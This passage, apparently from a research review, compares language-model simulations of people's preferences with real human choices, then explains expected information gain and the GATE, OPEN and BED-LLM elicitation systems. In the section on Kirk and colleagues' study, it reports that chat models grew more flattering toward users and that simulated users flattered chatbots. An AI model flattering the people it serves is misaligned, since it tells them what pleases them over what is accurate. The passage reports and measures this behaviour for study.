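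The pooled correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each is calculated from only four models, two of which people clearly preferred to the others. Sim-Judgement also ranked the pooled model above the personalised one, reversing the human order. That difference was small among people too, so the mistake is understandable, but a developer would need that comparison to decide whether personalised training is worthwhile. People often run comparisons because they expect a close result, and a correlation across all the options reveals little about how well a simulator predicts close results.

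### Why the totals can be right when the individuals are wrong

Suppose 600 of a town's 1,000 residents prefer the garden to the library. A simulator that randomly assigns 600 residents a preference for the garden and 400 a preference for the library gets the totals exactly right, but it agrees with only 52 per cent of residents on average ($0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4$). It wrongly assigns the library to as many people as it wrongly assigns the garden, so the errors cancel in the totals.

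A second simulator has just as little information about individuals but predicts that everyone prefers the garden. This is correct for 60 per cent of residents, so its individual accuracy is higher, but it omits the minority of 400. Individual accuracy and spread therefore need separate checks. When a model can't tell people apart, the easiest way to raise its individual accuracy is to predict the majority's answer for everyone.

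In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, people and simulators both tended to favour conversations in which the model wrote more, gave more specific advice and agreed more with the user, and the size of these effects did not differ significantly between them. The two trained models wrote longer replies than the others and scored higher for specificity and flattery. A judge with these tastes could therefore rank the four models roughly correctly overall without knowing anything about the participant.

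Sim-Dynamic appears to have come close to doing that. The odds of the personalised, pooled and prompted models being ranked first were about 1.7, 1.6 and 0.8 times those of the base model, which implies that people put the personalised model first in roughly a third of trials. Naming it as everyone's favourite would match people's choices about as often as Sim-Dynamic did (32.3 per cent). Sim-Judgement did better, at 40.1 per cent, but it was given the real conversations, and some of its advantage may come from evidence in them of which ones went well.

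### Position bias

The order of the four models affected the simulators' choices far more than people's. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order in every trial, so each position should contain the favourite about 25 per cent of the time if order had no effect. For people, the shares ranged from 23.2 to 28.6 per cent, with a slight advantage for the last position. Sim-Judgement chose the first model in 33.8 per cent of trials and the last in 15.0 per cent. Sim-Dynamic chose the first model about six times as often as the last, in 44.9 per cent of trials compared with 7.2 per cent.

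Because the researchers shuffled the order, each chat model benefited from the first position about equally often. The bias therefore added errors to individual rankings but mostly cancelled out in the pooled scores, which is another reason the two kinds of accuracy differed. If the researchers had always shown the base model first, GPT-4o might well have ranked it first overall.

Position bias, such as favouring the first option, seems to depend on the model and the task. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most of the models showed little preference for items near the top of a randomly ordered list, while people showed a much stronger one. A check on one simulator therefore can't replace a check on another.

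### What the simulated people talked about

In Sim-Dynamic, where the simulator had to come up with its own material, GPT-4o kept returning to standard debates such as universal basic income, remote work and work–life balance. The real participants also brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, immigration to the UK, and news from after GPT-4o's training data ended. Kirk and colleagues suggest that safety training led the model to avoid the more sensitive subjects.

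The researchers measured the loss of diversity among simulated users by turning each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculating the distance between messages from different users. In all four kinds of trial, simulated users' messages were much closer together than real users' messages. The gap was largest for emotional wellbeing, where the real conversations varied most.

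The simulated users also behaved differently from real ones. Another model scored every message from 1 to 10 on several traits. Real users wrote short, informal messages that averaged 7.3 for naturalness, while the simulated users' polished messages averaged 2.3. Simulated users often flattered the chatbot (3.4), which real users almost never did (1.2), and they tended to repeat details from their own profiles word for word.

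These differences changed how the chat models replied. The models were more specific, more opinionated and more inclined to flatter with simulated users than with people. In human conversations, flattery from the user led to more flattery in the model's next reply, but in simulated ones it led to slightly less. So the simulated users ranked conversations that differed systematically from the ones people had, even though the chat models were the same.

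### How far to trust the ceiling

The 0.57 in Kirk and colleagues' experiment is the agreement between two rankings of the same four conversations, both from a single session. Kirk and colleagues derived one ranking from each person's 0-to-100 ratings, and the person gave the other directly. Nobody repeated the task on another day. If people's opinions shift over a few weeks, the agreement between repeated judgements would be lower, and the simulators would be closer to it than they appear in the table.

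The ceiling suits Sim-Judgement better than Sim-Dynamic, because Sim-Judgement ranked the same conversations as the person, while Sim-Dynamic ranked new ones. A fair ceiling for Sim-Dynamic would come from people who have new conversations with the same four models and then rank them again. Some would surely change their order because a different conversation went well.

The choice of human measure also matters. People's ratings and the prices they were willing to pay agreed on the best model in 72.3 per cent of cases, but their stated favourite was the model they spoke to first, or wrote to most, in only about 30 to 39 per cent of cases. The highest accuracy to expect is therefore much lower when predicting behaviour than when predicting rankings.

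GPT-4o is also an old model, and pasting a profile into a prompt is a basic way to build a simulator. Kirk and colleagues say so and point to more advanced methods, including HumanLM. Their results are good evidence about a common practice, but not about how well the best simulators can do. Three other tests give some idea of how much such results depend on the model and the task.

### Choosing between designs

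Kuric and colleagues simulated 29 design tests containing 78 tasks, and compared the simulated and human totals for each task rather than matching individuals. In their main method, a single prompt described the whole audience and the model produced answers in batches of 20. GPT 4.1 found the people's favourite design in 53 per cent of tasks, which may not have been far above chance, since random guessing would find it half the time with two designs and a third of the time with three.

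The ceiling is probably well below 100 per cent. The tests averaged about 71 participants, and when two designs were nearly tied, a second group of that size could easily have preferred the other one. Repeating some of the tests with new people would show how often that happens.

The shares of people who chose each design differed significantly from the simulated shares in 44 per cent of tasks for GPT 4.1 and 38 per cent for GPT 5.2. The simulation may also have been wrong in other tasks, because a moderate difference can easily fail to reach significance with samples of this size.

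The clearest result was that simulation distorted the spread of choices. Kuric and colleagues measured spread by normalised entropy, which is 0 if everybody chooses the same design and 1 if the choices are evenly divided. Entropy averaged 0.86 for people and 0.93 for the simulated audience, which made the designs look more evenly matched than they were. When GPT 4.1 instead played participants one at a time, each with a separate persona, entropy fell to 0.28 because most personas chose the same one or two designs. With these personas, the simulated shares differed significantly from the real ones in 91 per cent of tasks.

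The same model overstated disagreement when it simulated a crowd and greatly understated it when it simulated the members separately. The second error is more worrying because simulated profiles are usually built from separate personas. Prompting for a whole audience matches the totals better, but it doesn't produce rankings for individual people.

### Choosing between policies

*Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* covers all four checks. In the Chilean part, 1,991 adults each made 20 choices between pairs of policy proposals. Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, then chose between the same pairs using personas that gave only each person's age, sex and position on a left–right scale. The best model agreed with the matching person 57.1 per cent of the time and the worst 51.0 per cent, compared with 50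 per cent for random choice.

The researchers also set aside each person's last two choices and compared several ways of predicting them. Picking the proposal that was more popular overall was right 67.9 per cent of the time. The three language models in this comparison were right between 53.0 and 61.4 per cent of the time, depending on the prompt and the order of the proposals. The popularity method had an advantage because it used the same people's first 18 choices, which means it needs the kind of survey that a simulator is supposed to replace. Still, the result means that these models had not captured what most Chileans wanted, let alone how individual Chileans differed.

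To measure spread, the researchers placed people and proposals on a two-dimensional map, where each person's position reflected their choices. They made separate maps for the real and simulated people, lined them up using the proposals, and compared how widely the people were scattered. The variance figures in the first section came from these maps. The researchers repeated the fit 270 times from different starting points, and the simulated people were less scattered than the real ones every time.

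Part of this compression comes from the personas. If two people have the same age, sex and political position, a model that always gives its most likely answer will choose the same option for both when shown the same pair of options. Fuller personas would allow more variety, but it might not match the variety among real people.

The models' choices also depended on the order of the proposals and the wording of the prompt. Swapping the two proposals changed between 12.3 and 31.2 per cent of choices across Chile, France and Brazil. The original prompt gave the political position as a number without explaining the scale. When the researchers added a note for one model, Qwen3-32B, that the ends of the scale meant extreme left and extreme right, 28.1 per cent of its choices changed in Chile, 20.5 per cent in France and 22.4 per cent in Brazil, but its agreement with the real people rose by only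 3 to 4 percentage points.

The note had a bigger effect on the political pattern. Before it, the differences between the simulated left and right in Chile ran roughly opposite to the real ones across the proposals, with a correlation of −0.44. Afterwards the correlation was 0.41. But the simulated Chileans also became more alike, as their variance fell from 6.2 to 1.6 per cent of the human figure. A researcher who checked only the left–right differences would have seen a large improvement and missed that the variance had become less realistic.

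### Choosing between lives

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result. The researchers wrote 28 short biographies of invented people, covering work, family, hobbies and death, and randomly varied details such as income and age at death. Participants read two at a time and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. The main analysis uses 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans, weighted to match the adult population on age, gender, race, education and income. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same choices and told it to answer as an adult American, with no other persona. They collected its answers before publishing the human results, so the model couldn't have learned those results in training.

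For choices between two options, average tau and the correlation that Abdel Haq and colleagues use both equal the share of cases where the simulated and human choices agree minus the share where they disagree.

| Whose choices | Correlation | Choices that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Two different people | 0.22 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 answering directly, and a person | 0.33 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 reasoning first, and a person | 0.36 | 68% |
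| The same person four weeks apart | 0.49 | 74% |

GPT-5.4's choices therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Another person's answer is a poor predictor because it may be careless or reflect an unusual taste. GPT-5.4 was more consistent than people and tended to choose what the majority chose, so its better performance doesn't mean it could predict individual tastes.

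The four-week gap makes this a more natural ceiling than two measures from one session. If a person answers at random some fraction $\nu$ of the time and otherwise follows a stable preference, her two answers are certain to match only when neither is random, which gives a correlation of $(1 - \nu)^2$. A correlation of 0.49 therefore implies $\nu = 0.30$. A simulator that always predicted her stable preference would have a correlation of $1 - \nu$, or 0.70, with her answers on any one occasion, and would match 85 per cent of them. Human self-consistency is therefore not a strict maximum, because a perfect simulator's predictions would be free of the random mistakes in her previous answers and so could predict her answers better.

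Abdel Haq and colleagues use the same model to separate carelessness from real disagreement. They estimate that, in an average pair, about 80 per cent of people truly prefer the same life. If GPT-5.4 always picked the majority's preference, apart from its own random errors, its correlation with people would be 0.38 or 0.39, which is close to its actual scores. It identified the majority's preference in an estimated 86 per cent of pairs when it answered directly and 92 per cent when it reasoned first, with a standard error of about 12 points on each estimate.

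To do much better, GPT-5.4 would have needed to account for differences between individuals. The researchers gave it each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added their answers to eight questions on topics such as risk, money and living a long life. With all this information, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.36 for direct answers and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 for reasoned ones. The details changed many of GPT-5.4's choices but didn't make them more accurate overall.

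The researchers used the choices to estimate how much income people would give up for a longer life or to avoid hardship at work. GPT-5.4's direct answers implied values within 50 per cent of the human ones. When it reasoned first, it predicted choices better but valued a longer life at more than twice the human figure. Its position bias when answering directly was opposite to people's and about five times as strong. When it reasoned first, its bias was in the same direction as people's but stronger.

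### What separates the good results from the bad ones

GPT-5.4's results on the life stories and the pooled scores for the chat models count in favour of using simulation to estimate what a typical person wants. The design and policy tests count against relying on it even for that. The results for individuals are weak throughout. The scores are easier to compare as the share of pairwise choices that match, because chance is then always 50 per cent.

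| Task and simulator | Matches with the person | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chat models, GPT-4o shown the conversations | 61% | 79% between a person's own ratings and ranking |
| Chat models, GPT-4o holding its own conversations | 56% | 79%, as above |
| Policy proposals in Chile, open-weight models | 53–61% | 68% for the more popular proposal |
| Life stories, GPT-5.4 | 66–68% | 71% for the majority's choice (estimated) |

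The tasks differ in how much people agree. Most people prefer a long, comfortable life with a happy family to a short and difficult one, so a model can do well by predicting the majority view. People's preferences among the four chat models were much more evenly split, and even the favourite came first in only about a third of trials. When there is less consensus, a simulator has to predict individual preferences to do well, and these simulators did that badly.

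The tasks also differ in how explicitly the options state what people base their preferences on. A life story gives the income, age at death and family circumstances, which are the things people weigh up. The reasons for liking a web page are harder to put into words. Kuric and colleagues found that the models often cited features that all the designs shared, or gave generic reasons such as clarity, whereas people described what made one option feel right to them.

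The age of the model explains some of the difference, but probably not most of it. Abdel Haq and colleagues also ran GPT-4o on the life stories, and its correlation with people was 0.28, below GPT-5.4's 0.33 to 0.36 but above the 0.22 between two people. Two other older models, GPT-4.1 and o3, did about as well as GPT-5.4. If a newer model improved on GPT-4o by the same proportion in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, Sim-Judgement's tau would rise from 0.22 to about 0.28, which is half the human ceiling. This is a rough guess, because a gain on one task may not carry over to another and the newest models may do better.

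Better information about each person may help more than a better model. In the study by Park and colleagues described in the previous section, personas with interviews and survey answers were about 12 points more accurate than demographic ones. Personal information helped the digital twins and GPT-5.4 far less, possibly because the test questions were less similar to the information in the personas. Peng and colleagues argue that it is hard to judge how well the method in an earlier version of the interview study would work on something new without knowing how closely the test questions resemble the interviews. A designer can check this by holding back the questions that are least like the rest and testing whether the persona still predicts those answers more accurately than guessing the most common answer.

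## Choosing questions when preferences are weights on known features

If a simulator can't predict an individual well, we can instead ask that person a few well-chosen questions. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a way to measure how much we can expect to learn from an experiment, and the same measure works for questions about preferences. It is easiest to use when we can write a person's preferences as a short list of weights, one for each feature of the options.

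### Expected information gain

The measure starts from entropy, which expresses uncertainty as a number. If a person's preferences $\theta$ could be any of several types, each with probability $p(\theta)$, the entropy in bits is

$$H[\theta] = -\sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\,\log_2 p(\theta).$$

Two equally likely types give an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy falls to 0.469 bits if one type has a probability of 90 per cent, and to 0 if the type is certain.

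An answer $y$ to a question $q$ changes the probabilities and therefore the entropy. The questioner has to choose the question before hearing the answer, so the expected information gain averages over the possible answers:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H[\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\,H[\theta \mid y, q].$$

This is the expected fall in uncertainty about the preferences. There is an equivalent formula that looks at the answer instead. The joint uncertainty about preferences and answer is the same whichever of the two you learn first:

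$$H[\theta] + \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,H[y \mid \theta, q] \;=\; H[y \mid q] + \mathbb{E}_{y}\,H[\theta \mid y, q].$$

Moving one term to each side gives

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H[y \mid q] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,H[y \mid \theta, q],$$

which is the entropy of the answer minus its average entropy once the preferences are known. A good question is therefore one whose answer is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if you knew what the person wanted.

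Suppose a reader is equally likely to be a science fan or a sports fan, and we can ask whether they would read a particular article.

| Article | Science enthusiast says yes | Sports fan says yes | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy once the type is known | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new space telescope | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| The physics of a tennis serve | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.881 | 0.734 | 0.147 |
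| Housing costs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

The questions about the telescope and about housing costs each have an even chance of a yes, so their answers are equally unpredictable. But either answer about the telescope makes one type 90 per cent likely, which cuts the entropy over types from 1 bit to 0.469, while either answer about housing leaves the types equally likely. A method that always picked the question with the least predictable answer would rank the two questions equally.

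The gain is an average, and a particular answer can increase uncertainty. If we were already 90 per cent sure that the reader was a science enthusiast, a "no" to the telescope article would take us back to even odds. This answer has an 18 per cent chance, but the question still reduces uncertainty by 0.211 bits on average.

The version based on answers is usually easier to compute. A program can keep a sample of $M$ equally likely candidate preferences, $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$, and work out how probable each answer is under each of them. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use a sample formula equivalent to this one:

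$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{y}\sum_{m=1}^{M} P(y \mid q,\theta_m)\,\log_2 \frac{P(y \mid q,\theta_m)}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m'} P(y \mid q,\theta_{m'})}.$$

With the two types of reader as the sample, it again gives 0.531 for the telescope.

The designer also has to decide which uncertainty the questions should reduce. In the town from the first section, asking Ruth to compare the library with the pool would reveal something about her preferences but couldn't change the vote. *VISTA* (2026) describes a system that scores questions by how much they are expected to reveal about the answers it has to predict, not about the underlying preferences. In *GUIDE*, Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026) score questions by how much they are expected to reduce uncertainty about how the person would rank the available options.

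There is some evidence that the measure agrees with human judgement. In a test described in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), one annotator chose the better question in each of 200 pairs, and in 153 of them chose the one with the higher normalised expected gain. The questions were meant to identify one candidate from a list, and such questions tend to have definite answers, so the agreement might be weaker for questions about preferences.

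### From weights to choices

To calculate the gain, a program needs the probability of each answer given a set of preferences. The Bradley–Terry model, which the second section used to turn choices into scores, can supply it. Instead of giving every option its own score, the designer describes an option $x$ by a list of feature values $\phi(x)$ and a person by a list of weights $\theta$. An option's score is the sum of each weight times the matching feature value, and

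$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta\cdot\phi(a)\, -\, \theta\cdot\phi(b))}}.$$

Say a reader's weights are 1.5 for science, −0.5 for politics, 0.4 for food and −0.2 for sport. An article about science and politics scores 1.0 and one about food and sport scores 0.2. The difference is 0.8, so the reader chooses the first article with probability 0.69. If every weight were twice as large, the probability would be 0.83. The weights therefore show how consistently the reader chooses, as well as how much each feature matters relative to the others.

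Weights are useful because they carry over to new options. An answer about two articles changes the predictions for every other article that shares their features, so a few answers can cover a large catalogue. This only works if the list includes the features the person cares about and their effects add up.

### GATE: telling a model to ask good questions

Another option is to skip the calculation and instruct a language model to ask informative questions. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, calling it generative active task elicitation (GATE). They gave GPT-4 a description of the subject and the conversation so far, and told it to ask something informative but easy to answer. Depending on the version, GPT-4 invented examples for the person to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended questions. It then read the transcript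 and gave the probability that the person would say yes to each test item.

The 388 participants spent up to five minutes on one of three subjects: which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses are valid. Some answered GPT-4's questions, while others wrote a paragraph about their preferences. For the articles, some groups labelled existing examples instead. The score was the rise in the probability that GPT-4 gave to people's actual answers, added up over the five minutes so that faster methods scored higher.

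In the paper's published version, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) report that the open-ended questions did better than all the alternatives for articles and email addresses, and about as well as the alternatives for bread. With only 20 to 30 people per method in each subject, they couldn't establish a significant advantage there. People generally found answering the questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less.

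Questions may help because people don't describe their own preferences well. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. GPT-4's predictions about email addresses were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information, although Li and colleagues say this could be noise.

They also had GPT-4 play the person answering the questions. It behaved much like people on articles and email addresses but not on the moral questions, so an elicitation method's results with simulated answerers may not hold for people.

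GATE does not explicitly track what is still uncertain about the user's preferences or calculate whether one question would be more informative than another. Its success depends on how well GPT-4 follows the instruction to ask informative questions. Li and colleagues suggested adding explicit measures of uncertainty.

### OPEN: combining a language model with the calculation

In 2024 several of the same researchers did that. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, built a system called OPEN, which uses GPT-4 for the language and a statistical model for the preferences. They tried it on recommending news articles, where it works as follows:

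1. GPT-4 names ten topics that might affect which articles people read, such as politics, technology, health and sport, and ranks them by importance.
2. The program sets a prior, meaning a probability distribution over the person's weights before any answers. Each weight has a normal distribution centred on zero, and the spread is larger for topics that GPT-4 ranked higher.
3. It scores every possible question by expected information gain and picks the best. A question compares two hypothetical articles, each with two of the ten topics.
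4. GPT-4 puts the question into words and invents an example article for each side, with a title and a one-sentence description.
5. The person picks one, and the program updates its estimate of the weights. It then goes back to step 3.

OPEN's prior is centred on zero, so it initially treats this reader as equally likely to like or dislike politics. GPT-4's ranking only affects how far the weight might be from zero in either direction. The spread for topic $i$ is a base value times $1.2 - 0.12i$. This formula only makes sense if $i$ starts at zero, because otherwise the tenth topic would have no spread, which would fix its weight at zero and rule out from the start that the topic mattered to the reader.

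Step 3 has few enough possible questions to check them all. Choosing two topics from ten gives 45 possible articles, which form 990 pairs. In 360 of those pairs, the two articles share a topic, which cancels out in the Bradley–Terry formula and leaves a direct comparison between the other two topics. The remaining 630 pairs involve four different topics.

Updating the weights exactly isn't practical, so the program uses a particle filter, which keeps a sample of possible weight vectors. Each vector is a list of ten numbers, a guess at the person's ten weights. Together, the vectors serve the same purpose as the two reader types in the example above. Handa and colleagues call them "personas", but unlike the role-play personas of earlier sections, they have no biographical details and no language model answers as them.

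When the person chooses article A, the program weights each vector in the sample by the probability it gave to that choice. If the sample had only two vectors, which gave A probabilities of 0.69 and 0.40, they would now count for 63 and 37 per cent of it. The program then fits a normal distribution to the reweighted vectors and draws a new sample from it. Without this redrawing, a few vectors would soon have nearly all the weight. But a normal distribution has only one peak, so if the answers suggest that a reader either loves sport or hates it, the fitted distribution will put a lot of probability on indifference, which the answers had made unlikely.

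To predict a choice between two real articles, the program has GPT-4 read them and rate how well each fits every topic. It then averages the Bradley–Terry probabilities over the sample. GPT-4 therefore affects the predictions through both its choice of topics and its ratings.

### What the human study of OPEN found

The participants were English speakers in the United States. They answered questions for five minutes, then chose between two real *New York Times* articles in each of 15 pairs, with each article shown as a headline and opening lines. Handa and colleagues recruited a new group for each of six combinations of question and prediction method.

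| Questions | Predictions | People |
|---|---|---|
| OPEN | OPEN's weights | 44 |
| Pairs chosen by GPT-4 | OPEN's weights | 48 |
| OPEN's, shown as feature values | OPEN's weights | 39 |
| OPEN | GPT-4, from the conversation | 44 |
| Pairs chosen by GPT-4 | GPT-4, from the conversation | 41 |
| Open-ended, written by GPT-4 | GPT-4, from the conversation | 39 |

The score was time-integrated delta accuracy. After each answer, the researchers calculated how much more accurate the predictions for the 15 pairs were than before the first answer. The score was the area under the curve of this gain over time. If two methods both gain ten points of accuracy, the one that gets there after one minute scores higher than the one that takes four.

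The full OPEN system had the highest score. With the same questions, OPEN's weights predicted choices better than GPT-4 did from the conversation. When both methods predicted with OPEN's weights, OPEN's questions worked better than pairs chosen by GPT-4, even though GPT-4 had the same list of topics. Showing people the raw feature values instead of a question in words made the results much worse, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused".

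When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions worked far better than pairwise questions, whether OPEN or GPT-4 had chosen the pairs. The full OPEN system still scored higher with pairwise questions, but it couldn't use open-ended ones because its update needs a choice between A and B. The study therefore shows that a statistical model made enough use of pairwise answers to outweigh the extra information in free-text answers, but not that pairwise questions are the better way to ask.

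Handa and colleagues also asked people to rank the ten topics by importance. Predictions from these rankings were worse than predictions from OPEN's learned weights. Reducing OPEN's weights to a ranking also made its predictions worse, so the amounts mattered as well as the order, as they did for the bidders in the first section.

The measure may favour OPEN when the prediction methods differ. With a prior centred on zero, OPEN's predictions before the first answer are close to guesses, so they have plenty of room to improve. GPT-4 may do better than chance from the start because it can tell which articles are popular, and the score doesn't count this initial accuracy. Comparisons in which both systems use OPEN's weights don't have this problem, and in those OPEN's questions did better than GPT-4's. But Handa and colleagues didn't include a group who answered randomly chosen pairs, so it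 isn't clear how much of OPEN's success came from maximising information gain.

### Later tests with real people

GATE and OPEN both used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. A current model would probably choose better questions on its own and might also make better predictions from a conversation. Later studies have tested parts of OPEN's design with newer models and larger groups of people.

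Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested whether features named by a language model help predict people's choices. Their model read pairs of options, wrote reasons someone might have for choosing each one, and condensed the reasons into ten dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas and emotional depth for films. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 20 choices by each person. The named dimensions predicted held-out choices more accurately than ten random dimensions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, with about 150 people in each comparison. A standard statistical method for finding the main dimensions of variation did about as well on films but worse on dilemmas. A language model's features are therefore useful, but part of their advantage is that people can read and correct them.

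In other groups, the program showed participants what it had inferred from each choice and let them correct it. For dilemmas, this raised accuracy by a further 4.5 points when participants could confirm or remove each inference, and by 2.3 points when they could change its strength. For films, only changing the strength improved accuracy, yet participants who could confirm or remove inferences still preferred the resulting summary of their tastes. A user's approval of a profile is therefore weak evidence that it predicts their choices.

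*Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) improves the prior by asking a language model to estimate trade-offs in familiar units, such as how many francs a Swiss traveller would pay to save an hour. If the answer is 30, each extra minute counts as much as half a franc, which fixes the weight on time relative to the weight on cost. Unlike OPEN's prior, this one includes an initial estimate of what the person likes.

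They tested the prior on seven datasets of people's choices about travel, cars, beer and credit cards, using 100 people from each. Before seeing any of a person's choices, it was 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than a prior centred on zero. Having the language model predict choices directly from past ones was never significantly better than using the prior and was up to 18 points worse, consistent with Handa and colleagues' findings. For the quality of predicted probabilities, the prior was about as useful as a survey of 6 to 40 other people. On most datasets it did almost as well without any details about the person, so its main contribution was general knowledge of the task.

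The model was bad at judging its own uncertainty. Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for a plausible range for each trade-off, but had to widen the ranges about sixteenfold before the program could learn properly from people's choices. They used a fixed spread instead. A prior that is too narrow affects which questions get chosen, because it makes the expected gain look small for the preferences the model has got wrong.

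Merker and colleagues came closest to testing the whole loop with people, but had only 12 participants. A simulated robot arm carried a cup of coffee, and participants compared pairs of movements that the program had chosen by information gain. The program's starting estimate came from demonstrations that had taught it one feature badly, such as the distance to keep from a laptop. In some conditions, the researchers corrected this estimate by making the program fully uncertain about that feature. In some, they told participants which feature to concentrate on. Both changes significantly improved what the program learned after ten questions, and they worked best together. Because the researchers had told participants what the robot should do, the study tested whether the program could recover assigned goals, not participants' own preferences.

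In simulations where only one feature was uncertain, using explanations to direct people's attention improved performance quickly at first, but performance later declined. Answers that consider only the distance to the laptop don't show how to balance that distance against keeping the cup upright.

These studies support OPEN's use of named features and explicit weights, but none tested questions chosen by information gain against randomly chosen ones on real people. The type of question may also need to change during a conversation. In a preliminary user study, *When and How to Ask* (2026) found that people mostly favoured questions about attributes early on, and questions about particular items once their preferences were clearer. However, the questions people like to receive may not be the ones that tell a recommender most about their preferences.

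### When the features are wrong or don't add up

Expected information gain counts only what an answer would reveal about the weights of features already in the model. Suppose a reader mainly wants short articles, but length isn't on the list of features. If the example articles about science happen to be longer than the others, the program will give science a negative weight. Choosing better questions won't correct this error, because none of the program's weight vectors includes length. OPEN's list of features stays fixed throughout the conversation.

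Merker and colleagues simulated a related error, in which the program wrongly classified a well-learned feature as uncertain and so reset its weight to zero. The predictions were worse from the start and remained so until the answers had replaced the lost information.

Preferences that aren't additive cause a different problem. A reader might like humorous articles about food but want serious ones about politics. If the program asks this reader to choose between a humorous and a serious article about food, the topic cancels out and the answer implies a higher weight for humour. The same question about politics implies a higher weight for seriousness. No set of additive weights fits both answers, so the program treats the disagreement as noise and settles on roughly equal weights. It then predicts an even chance for every comparison of this kind, and the expected gain from asking another one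 falls towards zero, as with the article on housing costs. The program will therefore stop asking, even though the reader's answers can be predicted from the topic.

A designer could add a feature for every pair of topics, but ten topics make 45 pairs, which means 55 weights to learn instead of ten. Tiwari and colleagues instead add rules to the weights, such as a condition under which an investor would reject a portfolio. They also criticise OPEN for letting a language model invent features that may not predict real decisions, and derive theirs from survey data and the measured properties of the options. Their system can also use free-text answers. A language model scores what each statement implies for every dimension, and the program treats the scores as evidence about the weights. In tests with simulated investors, the system made better recommendations than OPEN early in the conversation,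 but it still needs to be tested on people. *BED-LLM* (2025) avoids a fixed list of features by having a language model work with written descriptions of what a person might want.

Choosing questions carefully may not help if the model is wrong enough. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) simulated people who combined features in ways the program didn't allow for, or who used different features altogether. When the mismatch was large, carefully chosen questions did about as well as random ones. A few randomly chosen pairs are therefore worth including in any interview to check how well the program predicts the answers. The questions the program selects are a poor test, because it often gives their two possible answers nearly equal probability.

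Weights also can't represent incomplete preferences. If a program requires Ruth to choose between the library and the garden, and she has no view, she may answer differently at different times. The program will eventually score the two options equally, as if she were indifferent.

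## Choosing questions when the model supplies the possible preferences

A written profile can include conditions and unlisted features that a weighted sum of features leaves out. It might describe a person who loves slow science fiction, tolerates romance if the script is funny, and walks out of anything gory.

Describing preferences in paragraphs instead of weights doesn't change the definition of expected information gain, but it makes two parts of the calculation harder. With ten weights, a program can draw candidate preferences from a normal distribution, which covers every combination. Nobody can list every paragraph about someone's taste in films, so a language model has to write the candidates. The Bradley–Terry formula also no longer gives the probability of each answer, so the model has to predict it from the profile and the question.

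### How BED-LLM chooses a question

The fullest version of this approach is *BED-LLM*, which the previous section mentioned briefly. The researchers tried it on people's film tastes and on the game of 20 Questions, where the thing to discover is an animal, a celebrity or an object. In each round, the program does the following:

1. It asks a language model for a varied batch of hypotheses that fit the conversation so far. In the film test, each hypothesis is a paragraph about the user's tastes.
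2. It checks every hypothesis against every earlier answer. If the model gives any of those answers a probability below 0.2 under a hypothesis, the program rejects that hypothesis. The survivors all get equal weight.
3. It has the model propose several questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers.
4. For each question and each surviving hypothesis, the model predicts how likely each answer is. The program combines these probabilities into the expected gain, using the sample formula from the previous section.
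5. It asks the question with the highest gain and records the answer. Hypotheses that fit the new answer carry over to the next round.

The program used few hypotheses and questions. In 20 Questions, it aimed for at least 15 hypotheses and compared 15 questions per round. In the film test, it aimed for at least five hypotheses and compared eight questions. The researchers checked how many hypotheses the calculation needs in one game, and found that ten ranked five candidate questions in the same order as 85 did. That's reassuring for the game, but it is a single example, and the film test used only about half of those ten.

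In the game, the question-writing prompt also included the current hypotheses and an instruction to split them into roughly equal groups. The researchers left this out for films because almost any question will split five loosely worded profiles, and the split may not reflect anything important about the user.

### Why the hypothesis comes before the answer

A program could instead work in the opposite order, by having the model predict the answer first and then write a profile that fits it. In an ordinary probability model the order makes no difference, because both routes give the same joint probability of a profile and an answer. Language models don't respect this rule. In general,

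$$p(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta, q) \;\neq\; p(y \mid q)\,p(\theta \mid y, q)$$

when a model produces all four terms. The two formulas for expected gain in the previous section are equal only because the two sides of this expression normally are. With a language model they can rank questions differently, so the designer has to pick one.

*BED-LLM* starts with the profile because, in either order, the calculation needs only samples from the first term but needs probabilities from the second to compute an entropy. Language models are good at writing plausible samples of complicated things. If the profile comes first, the probabilities are over a handful of answers, such as the letters A to E, and the program can usually read them directly from the model. If the answer comes first, they are over whole paragraphs. Two paragraphs can describe the same tastes in different words, so an entropy over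 paragraphs partly measures variation in wording.

The researchers tested both orders in 20 Questions, where a hypothesis is only a name, so the difference should be fairly mild. With GPT-4o on the animal set, the success rate was 93 per cent with the hypothesis first and 70 per cent with the answer first. With Qwen2.5-72B, running the whole animal set took about two and a half hours with the hypothesis first and 41 hours with the answer first. The researchers considered the answer-first order unworkable for film profiles. They recommend it only where the answers are more complicated than the thing to be learned, as when a program asks for an essay to settle a yes-or-no question about its writer.

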